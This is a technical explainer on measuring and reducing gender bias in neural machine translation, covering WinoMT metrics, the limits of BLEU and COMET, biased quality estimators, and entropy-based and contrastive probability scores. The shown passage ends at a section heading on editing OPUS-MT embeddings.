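# Debiasing trained neural translation models: effects on gender accuracy and on model probabilities

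## How translation models assign gender and how their errors are counted

Machine translation systems often give people the wrong grammatical gender. For example, a system may use the masculine word for "doctor" when translating a sentence about a female doctor into Spanish or German, typically because masculine forms, or forms that fit a stereotype about the job, dominated its training text. Debiasing is any change to a trained model, or to the procedure that picks its output, meant to reduce these errors. Training a large model from scratch is slow and expensive, so many researchers start from a trained one. They edit the vectors that represent its words, train it a little further on a small dataset, or change how its output is chosen from the translations it proposes. How well these methods appear to work depends a good deal on the score researchers use, and some of the usual scores hardly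 change when the gender is wrong.

### Why the target language forces a choice

English nouns such as "doctor" and "nurse" have no gender. Their counterparts in Spanish, German and Hebrew nearly always do, and articles, adjectives and (in Hebrew) verbs must agree with them. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy". Saunders and Byrne take "she" to be the doctor, so a German translation has to open with the feminine *Die Ärztin* rather than the masculine *Der Arzt*. Spanish needs *la doctora* and, because it usually drops the pronoun, also has to show the gender in the word for "busy", which is *ocupada* for a woman and *ocupado* for a man.

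If the sentence is shortened to "The doctor had been busy", there is no right answer. The target language still requires a gender, and by convention most translations would use the masculine. A sentence is ambiguous if its context leaves the person's gender open, and unambiguous otherwise. Which sentences are ambiguous depends on how much text counts as context. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) includes passages where only a preceding sentence reveals the gender. On these, three commercial systems got between 50.5% and 61.3% right, depending on the language.

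### How the model arrives at a gendered word

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the source sentence and the decoder writes the translation. A tokenizer first splits the text into subword tokens. It keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones, so *Ärztin* may be a single token or may end in a separate token for the feminine *-in*. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers learned in training. The encoder then mixes these vectors across the sentence, which is how information from "she" can reach the vector for "doctor".

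The decoder works from left to right. At every step it combines the encoder's vectors with the tokens it has already written and computes a score *z* for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here *x* is the source sentence, *y* with the subscript *<t* is the translation so far, *v* is a candidate for the next token and *u* runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a complete translation is the product of the probabilities at each step, which researchers usually compute as a sum of logarithms. Some models, including those Currey and colleagues built, use a single table of vectors for the source embeddings, the target embeddings and the final layer that computes the scores. Editing such a table changes both the model's input embeddings and its output scores.

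Greedy search picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial translations (Saunders and Byrne kept four) and returns the most probable one at the end. With either method, the model often chooses a gender early. In German the article comes before the noun, so after *Der* the masculine *Arzt* almost has to follow, and a mistake can spread to later words. Saunders and Byrne's English-German model translated "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" with a masculine developer, *den Entwickler*, and then translated the unambiguous "she" as *er*, "he".

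The reader sees only the translation that this search selects. If the probability of the masculine version falls from 90% to 60% and that of the feminine version rises to 40%, the reader still sees the masculine version, and only a measure of the probabilities would detect the change.

### Missed cues, stereotypes and the masculine default

A wrong gender can come from three different faults, and a method that repairs one of them may leave the others alone.

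The plainest gender error is missing a cue in the source sentence. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, gave four commercial systems the simple sentence "That physician is a funny lady!" All four produced the masculine *médico* in Spanish, although "lady" shows that the physician is a woman. The error also occurs when the source language has grammatical gender. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) reports it in most of five widely used systems translating from German, where the noun itself can already be feminine.

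In stereotyping, by contrast, the occupation pulls the translation towards one gender. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put the adjective "pretty" before every woman's occupation and "handsome" before every man's. Google Translate's gender accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%, although the pronoun already showed each person's gender. In some sentences, the adjective's stereotype counteracted the occupation's where the pronoun had not.

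The masculine default is a model's tendency to choose masculine forms when nothing in the sentence calls for them. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) traces the observation to 2014, when Schiebinger attributed masculine pronouns in translation tools to their frequency in the training data. A simple count of gendered sentences does not fully explain the default, however. In Saunders and Byrne's English-German data, sentences with masculine words such as "he" or "man" outnumber those with feminine words by 2.4 to 1. In their English-Spanish data, from United Nations documents, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, yet the Spanish model had the stronger masculine default. The feminine words in the English-Spanish data appear mostly in phrases like "violence against women", which do not teach a model the feminine form of "engineer".

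The cause of an error is rarely clear from a single example. A female doctor translated as masculine fits all three descriptions. A male nurse translated as feminine suggests a stereotype, while a female nurse translated as masculine suggests the masculine default. To tell the causes apart, a test set needs men and women in both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs.

### WinoMT and its scores

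Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT for this purpose, and it has become the usual test. They combined two existing English collections, Winogender and WinoBias, into a set of 3,888 sentences. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation or role and uses a pronoun for one of them. In the earlier work on these collections, people agreed on the right referent roughly 95% of the time. The set has 1,826 masculine, 1,822 feminine and 240 neutral sentences. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that 1,584 sentences match the stereotype for the job, 1,584 go against it and 720 do neither. Jobs count as stereotypically male or female according to US labour statistics.

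The model first translates every sentence. An alignment program, *fast_align*, then finds the word in each translation that corresponds to the English occupation, such as *doctor* or *doctora* in Spanish. A morphological analyser for the target language identifies the gender of that word and its article, and a script compares the result with the gender in the English annotation. This procedure does not require human reference translations.

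Alignment and analysis can both fail, so Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples from every system and language. The automatic labels agreed with the human ones 87% of the time on average, and the humans agreed with each other 90% of the time. Some of the remaining errors come from the languages themselves. In Hebrew without vowel marks, the words for a male and a female baker are spelled the same. In French and Italian, the masculine and feminine articles both shorten to *l'* before a vowel, and the Spanish *sastre*, "tailor", has no feminine form. Stanovsky and colleagues also warned that the sentences are artificial and that a model could easily overfit to them, which is a concern for debiasing methods that train on similar sentences.

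Four numbers summarise the outcome:

- Gender accuracy is the percentage of unambiguous sentences in which the translated person has the correct grammatical gender.
- ΔG is the F1 score on masculine referents minus the F1 score on feminine ones. F1 combines precision (how many of the masculine outputs are right) with recall (how many of the men come out masculine) in a harmonic mean.
- ΔS is the score on stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues use F1 here too, while Saunders and Byrne define it as a difference in accuracy, so small discrepancies between papers mean little.
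- The masculine-to-feminine ratio divides the number of masculine outputs by the number of feminine ones. On WinoMT it should be close to 1.

Both gaps are best near zero, and a large negative value is as bad as a large positive one. Ambiguous sentences have no correct answer, so evaluators commonly just count masculine and feminine outputs. If the source language has no gender, as with Basque, they can also compare the occupations in the translation with real employment figures, as *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) does.

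Each of the four numbers can be misleading on its own. For example, a model that makes everybody masculine would get half of the stereotypical sentences right on a balanced set (the male doctors) and half of the anti-stereotypical ones (the male nurses), so its ΔS would be zero. It would show no stereotyping, but only because it gives everyone the same gender. Its ΔG would be about 67, because its F1 would be 67 for masculine and 0 for feminine.

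Saunders and Byrne ran into a real case that comes close. These are the scores of their three models before any debiasing:

| English into | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS | Masculine : feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.1 | 18.6 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| Spanish | 49.6 | 36.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Hebrew | 51.3 | 15.1 | 26.4 | 2.2 |

A reader who looked only at ΔS would pick the Spanish model as the fairest by a wide margin. It produced masculine forms more than six times as often as feminine ones, and that is why the gap is so small. A debiasing method that got this model to write more feminine forms could well push ΔS up, if the new feminine forms went to nurses before they went to doctors. (Saunders and Byrne went on to fine-tune all three models on a few hundred gender-balanced sentences.)

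ΔG can likewise make a system look less biased than it is. In the 2019 tests, Microsoft Translator had a ΔG of 0.0 in German and the highest gender accuracy of any system in any language, 74.1%. It handled men and women equally well overall, but its ΔS was 30.2 because it did much better with both when they held the jobs stereotypically expected of their gender.

### Why BLEU and COMET miss most of this

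Developers judge a translation model mainly by general quality, which for years they measured with BLEU. BLEU counts how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises output that is too short. Take *La doctora le dijo a la enfermera que había estado ocupada* as the reference. A version with *El doctor* and *ocupado* gets three words out of eleven wrong, and its BLEU falls from 100 to about 68. Three harmless synonyms in the same places would lower the score by the same amount. Few sentences in a general test set have translations that depend on a person's gender. In Saunders and Byrne's training data, for example, only 11–12% of the sentence pairs contained a gendered English word. If one sentence in a hundred had this error, the score for the whole set would fall by a fraction of a point.

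COMET, the main successor to BLEU, is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings from the source sentence, the machine translation and a reference (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020). It follows human judgement more closely than BLEU does, and having the source helps it, in principle, to detect gender errors. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about *die Bäckerin*, a female baker, where the English reference has only "the baker". Many reference-based metrics never use the source, so they have no basis for scoring "the female baker" above "the male baker".

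Another weakness of COMET is that it pools the vectors of all tokens into one vector per sentence before computing a score (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020). Changing a single ending probably has little effect on that vector. Results in *FairTranslate* (2025) are consistent with this. On ambiguous English sentences that Google's Gemma2-2B translated into French, BLEU was 41.3 for masculine examples and 36.7 for feminine ones, while COMET was 89.4 and 88.3.

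BLEU can show gender differences in translation quality when masculine and feminine sentences are scored separately. On the gender-balanced sentences of MT-GenEval, where each English sentence exists in a masculine and a feminine version, Currey and colleagues found BLEU 9.6 points higher on average for the masculine versions. A German speaker who checked a sample found that part of the difference was real and unrelated to gendered words, because the rest of the sentence was also translated worse when it was about a woman. Developers can miss this difference when they report one average over a general test set.

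Renduchintala and colleagues measured how much that average can hide. They wrote SimpleGEN, a set of 1,332 short template sentences such as "My sister is a physician", in which a word like "sister" or "lady" always makes the person's gender clear. They trained English-Spanish and English-German models with common methods for speeding up translation: greedy search, fewer decoder layers, a faster attention mechanism that averages over earlier tokens, and less precise 8-bit numbers. The pattern is clearest in the German results.

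| English-German model | BLEU | Correct gender, stereotypical (%) | Correct gender, anti-stereotypical (%) | Women in stereotypically male jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.2 | 67.7 | 39.7 | 31.6 |
| Greedy search only | 26.7 | 65.0 | 39.2 | 29.7 |
| Averaged attention only | 27.1 | 68.5 | 33.0 | 23.9 |
| All speed-ups together | 24.7 | 61.0 | 23.3 | 14.8 |

The most telling row is averaged attention, where BLEU fell by only 0.1 but anti-stereotypical accuracy fell by almost seven points. A developer who checked only BLEU would happily accept that loss for faster output and miss the drop in accuracy. Greedy search lowered BLEU more but reduced anti-stereotypical accuracy far less. With all the speed-ups combined, translation took a fifth of the time, BLEU fell by 9% in relative terms and anti-stereotypical accuracy fell by 41%. These models are from 2021 and the particular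 speed-ups have aged, but the gap between the two kinds of score has not closed.

### Automatic judges with a bias of their own

Many developers now filter training data and choose among candidate translations using quality estimation, which scores a translation against the source alone, without a reference translation. A bias in the estimator can therefore carry over into the models. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) tested 11 estimators on pairs of human translations that differ only in gender. Most scored the masculine version higher when the English left the gender open, and ten made more mistakes about women than about men when the English made the gender clear. In the clear cases, for instance, xCOMET XL preferred the wrong form 10% of the time, and did so 1.8 times as often for women as for men.

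As with the Spanish ΔS, similar results for men and women can be misleading. An estimator that used the language model Mistral 7B treated the two genders almost equally because it could hardly distinguish the masculine and feminine forms. When the gender cue was in the preceding sentence, it gave both forms the same score 85% of the time. A lower error rate can also mislead. When Zaranis and colleagues gave the estimator CometKiwi 22 a translation of the preceding sentence, its error rate fell from 28% to 19%, but nearly all the improvement was for men. Its error rate had been slightly lower for women than for men, and was now almost seven times as high for women as for men.

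If developers kept only English-Italian pairs that scored at least 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL, they would retain 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the equally valid feminine ones. The effect of reranking is less predictable. When Zaranis and colleagues used an estimator to choose among 50 candidate translations of ambiguous sentences, the surplus of masculine output grew slightly with CometKiwi 22 and shrank slightly with CometKiwi 23 XXL.

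Pairs of this kind do not exist in every language, which limits how far the test can be extended. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticises GAMBIT+, a challenge set that tests estimators in much the same way, for including Icelandic. An earlier survey of 394 Icelandic occupation terms found that 381 were masculine, with few feminine counterparts, and GAMBIT+ uses invented words for the missing forms.

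Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, found the same bias in newer quality estimators. Every conventional estimator they tried scored feminine translations of gender-ambiguous sentences below masculine ones, by up to 10% in French. To correct this, they have a language model write gender-swapped versions of a translation and check them against the source. The more the estimator's scores differ between versions without good reason, the more weight the method gives to the language model's own judgment. For sentences with an explicit gender, this raised the share of pairs in which CometKiwi 22 preferred the correct gender from 95.0% to 97.3% in Arabic and from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi.

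## What accuracy scores and probability scores each detect

A shift in a model's probabilities affects gender accuracy only if it changes the gender in the translation. Suppose a model has only two possible translations for a sentence about a female mechanic, one feminine and one masculine. Raising the feminine version's probability from 10% to 40% leaves the output masculine. Raising it from 45% to 55% corrects the output, although the shift is only a third the size.

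The threshold is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the feminine version's probability to the masculine version's. Log-odds are zero when both versions are equally likely and negative when the masculine one is more likely. Raising the feminine probability from 10% to 40% increases the log-odds by 1.79, from −2.20 to −0.41. Raising it from 45% to 55% increases them by only 0.40, but they cross zero. If an edit adds 0.40 to the log-odds of every sentence in a test set, the more likely gender changes only in sentences that started between −0.40 and zero. This corrects the translation if the sentence is about a woman and makes it wrong if the sentence is about a man.

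In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) tested OPUS-MT, a family of free encoder-decoder models. They sampled 128 translations of "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" before and after an edit to the models' embeddings. The number of samples with a feminine mechanic rose from 43 to 55 in Spanish and from 72 to all 128 in Ukrainian. The more common gender stayed masculine in Spanish and feminine in Ukrainian, even though the probabilities changed substantially in Ukrainian.

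### Default, stereotype and cue as separate terms

Whether an edit helps also depends on which influence it changes. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the log-odds of the feminine form be a sum of three terms:

$$\log\frac{p_f}{p_m} = d + s + c$$

Here *d* is the model's default, *s* is the effect of the occupation's stereotype and *c* is the effect of the cue from the context. Real networks may not simply add these influences together, but the sum is enough to show how they interact.

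In this example, the default is −1.5, which favours the masculine. The stereotype is −1.5 for a mechanic, 0 for a writer and +1.5 for a nurse. The cue is +1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for "they". The table gives the probability of the feminine form, first for this model and then after each of three edits: setting the default to zero, setting every stereotype to zero, and strengthening the cue from 1 to 2.5.

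| Person | Original (%) | No default (%) | No stereotypes (%) | Stronger cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic, "she" | 12 (wrong) | 38 (wrong) | 38 (wrong) | 38 (wrong) |
| Writer, "she" | 38 (wrong) | 73 | 38 (wrong) | 73 |
| Nurse, "she" | 73 | 92 | 38 (wrong) | 92 |
| Mechanic, "he" | 2 | 8 | 8 | under 1 |
| Writer, "he" | 8 | 27 | 8 | 2 |
| Nurse, "he" | 27 | 62 (wrong) | 8 | 8 |
| Correct | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

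Without the masculine default, the model gets the female writer right but the male nurse wrong, because the default no longer offsets the stereotype that nurses are women. Gender accuracy therefore stays at four out of six. ΔG would improve because the model is now equally accurate for men and women. ΔS would get worse because, among the mechanics and nurses, the model still gets both stereotypical cases right but now gets both anti-stereotypical cases wrong instead of one.

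Removing the stereotypes does more harm than good here. The model had translated the female nurse correctly only because the stereotype about her job outweighed the masculine default, and now it translates all six people as masculine. ΔS falls to zero, as it did for the all-masculine model in the previous section. However, the probability of the feminine form for the female mechanic more than triples, from 12% to 38%. If a second edit then weakened the default by a little over 0.5, the model would translate all three women as feminine and all three men would stay masculine.

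Of the three edits, only the stronger cue makes the right answer more likely for everybody, including the men. It also corrects the female writer. All three edits raise the probability of the right answer for the mechanic from 12% to exactly 38%, so nobody could tell the edits apart from her sentence alone. Raising the cue above 3 would correct the mechanic as well.

The edits also differ on ambiguous sentences, which gender accuracy leaves out. A sentence with "they" has no gender cue, so strengthening the cue changes nothing. Removing the default raises the writer from 18% feminine to 50%, but it also raises the nurse from 50% to 82%. Removing the stereotypes puts all three people at 18%. Researchers need a measure of the model's whole output distribution to detect changes like these.

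### Log probability and surprisal

The simplest such measures start from the log probability of one complete translation:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A translation's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Each of these is zero or negative, so longer translations tend to have lower log probabilities. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens to offset this.

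The log probability difference compares a correctly gendered translation with a wrongly gendered one:

$$\Delta\log p = \log p(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{wrong}} \mid x)$$

The probability score is the log-probability of the translation with the correct gender minus that of the translation with the wrong gender, and it should be positive. If these two translations are the only candidates, the score is the log-odds of the correct gender. It therefore detects a rise in the correct gender's probability from 10% to 40%, which gender accuracy misses because the wrong gender is still more likely.

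Dividing a difference in log probability by the wrong quantity can hide how large it is. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report Δlog prob values between 0.00 and 0.02 on WinoMT. These fit the difference between the log probabilities of the correct and wrong translations divided by their average, apparently with the sign dropped. For French, OPUS-MT gave the correct translations an average log probability of −197.10 and the wrong ones −195.11, which makes the wrong gender about seven times as likely. The multilingual language model Tower+ gave −661.37 and −677.52, which favours the correct gender by a factor of about ten million. The reported values are 0.01 for OPUS-MT and 0.02 for Tower+. Most of each log probability comes from words unrelated to gender, so dividing by it makes these opposite results look almost alike.

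Surprisal is the negative of the log probability:

$$I(y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A translation with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.61. The surprisal difference, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues call relative surprisal, is

$$\Delta I = \frac{I(y_{\text{correct}}) - I(y_{\text{wrong}})}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(I(y_{\text{correct}}) + I(y_{\text{wrong}})\right)}$$

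ΔI is negative when the correct gender is less surprising, so lower is better. With the plain definition of surprisal, ΔI would have the same weakness as the scaled Δlog prob. It becomes more useful when the definition of surprisal accounts for similar translations.

### Entropy over words, meanings and genders

Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal over all possible translations:

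$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero if one translation has all the probability and 0.69 if two share it equally. It can also be computed for ambiguous sentences, where a model without a gender preference should spread its probability over both genders.

The trouble is that Shannon entropy also rises when a model merely has several wordings to choose from. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which count as different outputs although they answer a question identically. Their remedy is to sample several answers and put two of them in the same cluster if each entails the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these clusters *c*:

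$$H_{SE} = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

For translation, Staliūnaitė and colleagues use a neural network trained to recognise entailment. They expect it to separate translations that differ in gender, because "a male mechanic called" does not entail "a female mechanic called". They also define gender entropy, which uses the same formula but clusters translations by the gender of the translated noun, as identified by a morphological parser. It is the most direct of these measures, but it misses gender anywhere else in the sentence. When OPUS-MT translated one sentence about a female courier into Russian, the noun was always masculine, so the gender entropy was 0.00 even though the verb was sometimes masculine and sometimes feminine.

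Similarity-sensitive entropy (S3E) registers the change in the verb, and its value for the courier was 0.65. Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, adapted it from ecology, where it measures biodiversity while treating related species as partly the same. A function *S* rates the similarity of two translations from 0 to 1, and surprisal then depends on how much a translation resembles the model's output as a whole:

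$$I_{S3E}(y) = -\log \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,S(y, y')$$

$$H_{S3E} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,I_{S3E}(y)$$

S3E equals Shannon entropy if *S* is 1 for identical translations and 0 for all others, and it equals semantic entropy if *S* is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. S3E is never larger than Shannon entropy, and it is zero if all translations count as the same.

In practice, *S* is the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors, which is nearly always high for translations of the same sentence. Cheng and Vlachos often found values above 0.8 between random samples, so they raise the similarity to the power *e*^α, where α is tunable. With α = 4, the exponent is about 55, which turns a similarity of 0.98 into 0.33 and one of 0.80 into almost zero. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tuned α so that S3E followed the entropy of the parser's gender labels as closely as possible. Their version is therefore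 partly fitted to gender, although other differences in meaning still affect it.

Summing over every possible translation is infeasible, so all these entropies are estimated from samples. The sampling also has a probability cutoff, below which tokens are discarded before each draw. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give theirs as 0.2, and Cheng and Vlachos used 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.2, a feminine article that rises from 5% to 15% never appears in the samples, so the estimated entropy does not change.

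### A worked example of the entropy difference

The entropy difference compares unambiguous sentences with ambiguous ones:

$$\Delta H = \frac{H_{\text{unambiguous}} - H_{\text{ambiguous}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_{\text{unambiguous}} + H_{\text{ambiguous}}\right)}$$

A model should be more certain when the gender is clear, so ΔH should be negative. It ranges from −2 to 2.

Suppose a model translates "The doctor finished her shift" and "The doctor finished their shift" into Spanish, with ten samples for each. The verbs *terminó* and *acabó* both mean "finished".

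| Translation | Samples for "her" | Samples for "their" |
|---|---|---|
| *La doctora terminó su turno* | 4 | 1 |
| *La doctora acabó su turno* | 2 | 0 |
| *El doctor terminó su turno* | 3 | 5 |
| *El doctor acabó su turno* | 1 | 4 |

For "her", six samples are feminine and four are masculine, so the gender entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.673. For "their", one is feminine and nine are masculine, which gives an entropy of 0.325. The relative difference is ΔH = (0.673 − 0.325) / 0.499 = 0.70. The model is less certain of the gender when the sentence specifies it than when it does not, which is typical of a strong masculine default.

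For S3E, suppose two translations have a similarity of 0.9 if only the verb differs and 0.5 if the gender differs. The expected similarity of *La doctora terminó su turno* to a sample for "her" is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.78, so its surprisal is 0.248. The masculine version with the same verb has an expected similarity of 0.69 and a surprisal of 0.371. The resulting ΔI of −0.40 correctly shows that the feminine version fits the model's output better. The entropy is the average surprisal over all ten samples.

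| Measure | Entropy for "her" | Entropy for "their" | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1.280 | 0.943 | 0.30 |
| Gender entropy | 0.673 | 0.325 | 0.70 |
| S3E | 0.306 | 0.149 | 0.69 |

The choice between two verbs raises both Shannon entropies and makes the difference between them proportionally smaller. The verbs have little effect on S3E, so it is close to gender entropy. Semantic entropy would equal gender entropy if the entailment network treated the two verbs as equivalent and the two genders as different. If the network treated *el doctor* as covering a woman too, which Spanish usage often allows, all the translations would fall into one cluster and semantic entropy would be zero.

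None of the entropies depends on which gender is correct. A model that split the samples for "their" evenly would have the ideal gender ΔH of −2 whether it made the doctor feminine in all ten samples for "her" or masculine in all ten. The mechanic from the beginning of this section shows how this complicates the reading of a debiasing result. The Spanish and Ukrainian edits both made the correct gender more common. In Spanish, feminine samples rose from 43 to 55 out of 128, which raised the gender entropy from 0.64 to 0.68. In Ukrainian, the entropy fell from 0.69 to zero.

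### Contrastive scoring

Contrastive scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and an incorrect translation of each test sentence, without requiring the model to produce a translation. The model gets credit if the correct translation has the higher probability, so the score uses only the sign of the difference in log probability (Δlog prob). *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) applied this method to translation with about 97,000 English-German pairs, using simple rules to add one error to each human translation. One rule changed the gender of a definite article.

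The method takes little compute and avoids WinoMT's alignment and parsing errors, as well as interference from unrelated mistakes in a model's own translation. But as Sennrich pointed out, comparing two translations does not show which translation the model assigns the highest probability. That translation may contain the error even if the model scores the correct version above the incorrect one, and it may be free of the error even if the model scores the incorrect version higher. One model in the study gave a better score to a German sentence that used a plural verb for the footballer Robert Lewandowski than to the correct version. Its own translation used a more common word order and had the correct verb. The negative log-probability per character was twelve times as high for the human translation as for the model's own, so the test compared two sentences the model was very unlikely to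 produce.

The methods can disagree even on likely sentences. Suppose a German translation about a female doctor starts with *Die* with a probability of 35% and with *Der* with 60%. After *Die*, the noun is *Ärztin* 90% of the time. After *Der*, it is *Arzt* 50% of the time and *Doktor* 40%. *Die Ärztin* therefore has a probability of 31.5% and *Der Arzt* 30%, so contrastive scoring counts the model's gender choice as correct. Beam search would also find *Die Ärztin* if it kept both openings. Greedy search would start with *Der* and write *Der Arzt*, and about 60% of random samples would be masculine.

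Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, built ContraPro, the best-known contrastive test of gender agreement, which covers pronouns for things rather than people. In its 12,000 film and television subtitles, the English "it" has to become *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of a noun that usually appears in an earlier sentence. If "it" refers to a bat (*eine Fledermaus*), the correct pronoun is *sie*, and the two altered translations use *er* and *es* instead. Müller and colleagues wrote that the test shows only whether the model gives the human translation a higher probability than the altered one. They also warned that the model receives the human translation of the preceding text during scoring, whereas in actual use it has to rely on its own translation.

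### Where the scores and the written translations disagree

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, examined how misleading contrastive scores can be by testing for errors that translation models almost never make. One test replaced a random noun in a German sentence with *Ding* ("thing"). Another used the genitive instead of the dative after certain prepositions, a mistake people make when they try to sound correct. A sensible test for such errors should give every model a score close to 100%.

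Vamvas and Sennrich ran the tests on large models and on small distilled ones trained on a large model's translations. When the tests started from human translations, the distilled models scored 94.7% on the *Ding* test and 91.2% on the genitive test. Taken at face value, the *Ding* score means they would use the absurd noun in about one sentence in twenty, but in practice they did not. When the tests started from machine translations, the scores rose to 98.7% and 99.6%. Scores also rose for realistic errors. On pairs where the wrong version had lost the negative prefix *un-*, the distilled models scored 78.3% with human translations and 93.9% with machine translations.

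Their explanation is that human translations are too unlike what a model would write. They measured the gap as the difference in log probability per token between the model's own translation and the better-scoring member of the pair. For the distilled models on the *Ding* test, the gap was 2.5 with human translations and 0.7 with machine translations. They recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a model will write, but still consider human-written pairs useful for testing how a model handles unusual text.

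This criticism also applies to Δlog prob and, to some extent, to ΔI. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had professional translators write a masculine and a feminine version of 100 WinoMT sentences. OPUS-MT assigned the correct versions average log probabilities between about −150 and −197, depending on the language, which is very low for sentences of this length. A debiased model could rank versions this improbable differently and still produce the same translations as before.

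*Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) reports the largest disagreement. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt turned ContraPro into a writing test, in which the model translates the passage and succeeds if its translation contains the right pronoun and no wrong one. The two systems below differ in the source of their whole-document training examples. One used both ordinary translated documents and back-translated ones, in which a machine had translated original target-language text into English. The other used only the back-translated documents.

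| Target language and training documents | Right version scores higher (%) | Right pronoun written (%) | Right pronoun written after a given beginning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, both kinds | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| German, back-translated only | 77.9 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| French, both kinds | 95.1 | 62.5 | 74.7 |
| French, back-translated only | 94.8 | 77.3 | 75.7 |

The two systems get almost the same contrastive scores, but they differ by 23 points when they have to write the German pronoun. Scores in the first two columns are not strictly comparable with each other, because the contrastive scores cover the whole test set and the writing scores cover only the cases that depend on an earlier sentence. The two systems can still be compared within each column. A good translation that avoids the pronoun can also fail the writing test, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points.

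For the last column, the model continued the human translation from the word before the pronoun, and the gap disappeared. Both systems could choose the right pronoun when the preceding text was correct, but only the stronger one did so reliably in its own translations. The weaker German system wrote *es* in 94.3% of the cases where it was correct, but *sie* in only 29.9% and *er* in only 20.7%. The stronger system scored 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8% for the same pronouns. The weaker system defaulted to the neuter, much as systems default to the masculine for people, and contrastive scoring did not reveal this.

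Researchers still use probability comparisons. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defends them as evidence of what a model has learned about grammar, provided the two sentences match closely in other respects. This is compatible with the finding that a model may not use what it has learned when it generates text. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still relies on ContraPro and converts a newer test of generated translations back into contrastive form.

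For the gender of people, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. They used the MT-GenEval passages in which only the preceding sentence reveals the gender, and compared a model that saw one sentence with a model that also saw the one before it. These are the English-German results:

| Referents and model input | Right version scores higher (%) | Right form written (%) | Wrong form written (%) |
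|---|---|---|---|
| Women, one sentence | 16.4 | 4.9 | 66.7 |
| Women, with preceding sentence | 47.1 | 22.9 | 47.8 |
| Men, one sentence | 92.0 | 71.1 | 5.6 |
| Men, with preceding sentence | 91.5 | 67.3 | 6.7 |

On both tests, the extra sentence greatly improved results for women and did not improve them for men. Contrastive accuracy for women rose by 31 points, but the share of correctly written feminine forms rose by only 18. In the remaining translations, the model wrote neither the feminine nor the masculine form. In French, contrastive accuracy for women also rose more, from 14.2% to 42.1%, while the share of correctly written forms rose from 8.9% to 29.7%.

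As in the log-odds illustration, a new cue raised accuracy less for women when the job stereotype favored the masculine form. In German, contrastive accuracy rose from 17.3% to 56.0% for women in stereotypically female jobs, but only from 18.0% to 40.0% for women in stereotypically male jobs.

Gete and Etchegoyhen also found a case where only the default seems to have moved. They translated parliamentary speech from genderless Basque into Spanish, and added a preceding sentence that gave no hint of anyone's gender. Overall contrastive accuracy stayed at 50%, but accuracy on masculine cases rose from 90% to 98% while accuracy on feminine cases fell from 10% to 2%. The share of feminine cases that the model wrote correctly fell from 4% to zero. When the added sentence came from a TED talk instead, contrastive accuracy on feminine cases was 12%, and the model wrote 4% of them correctly. The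 parliamentary sentence had apparently indicated only that the subject was politics, where the model's training data favoured men.

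## Removing gender from the embeddings of OPUS-MT

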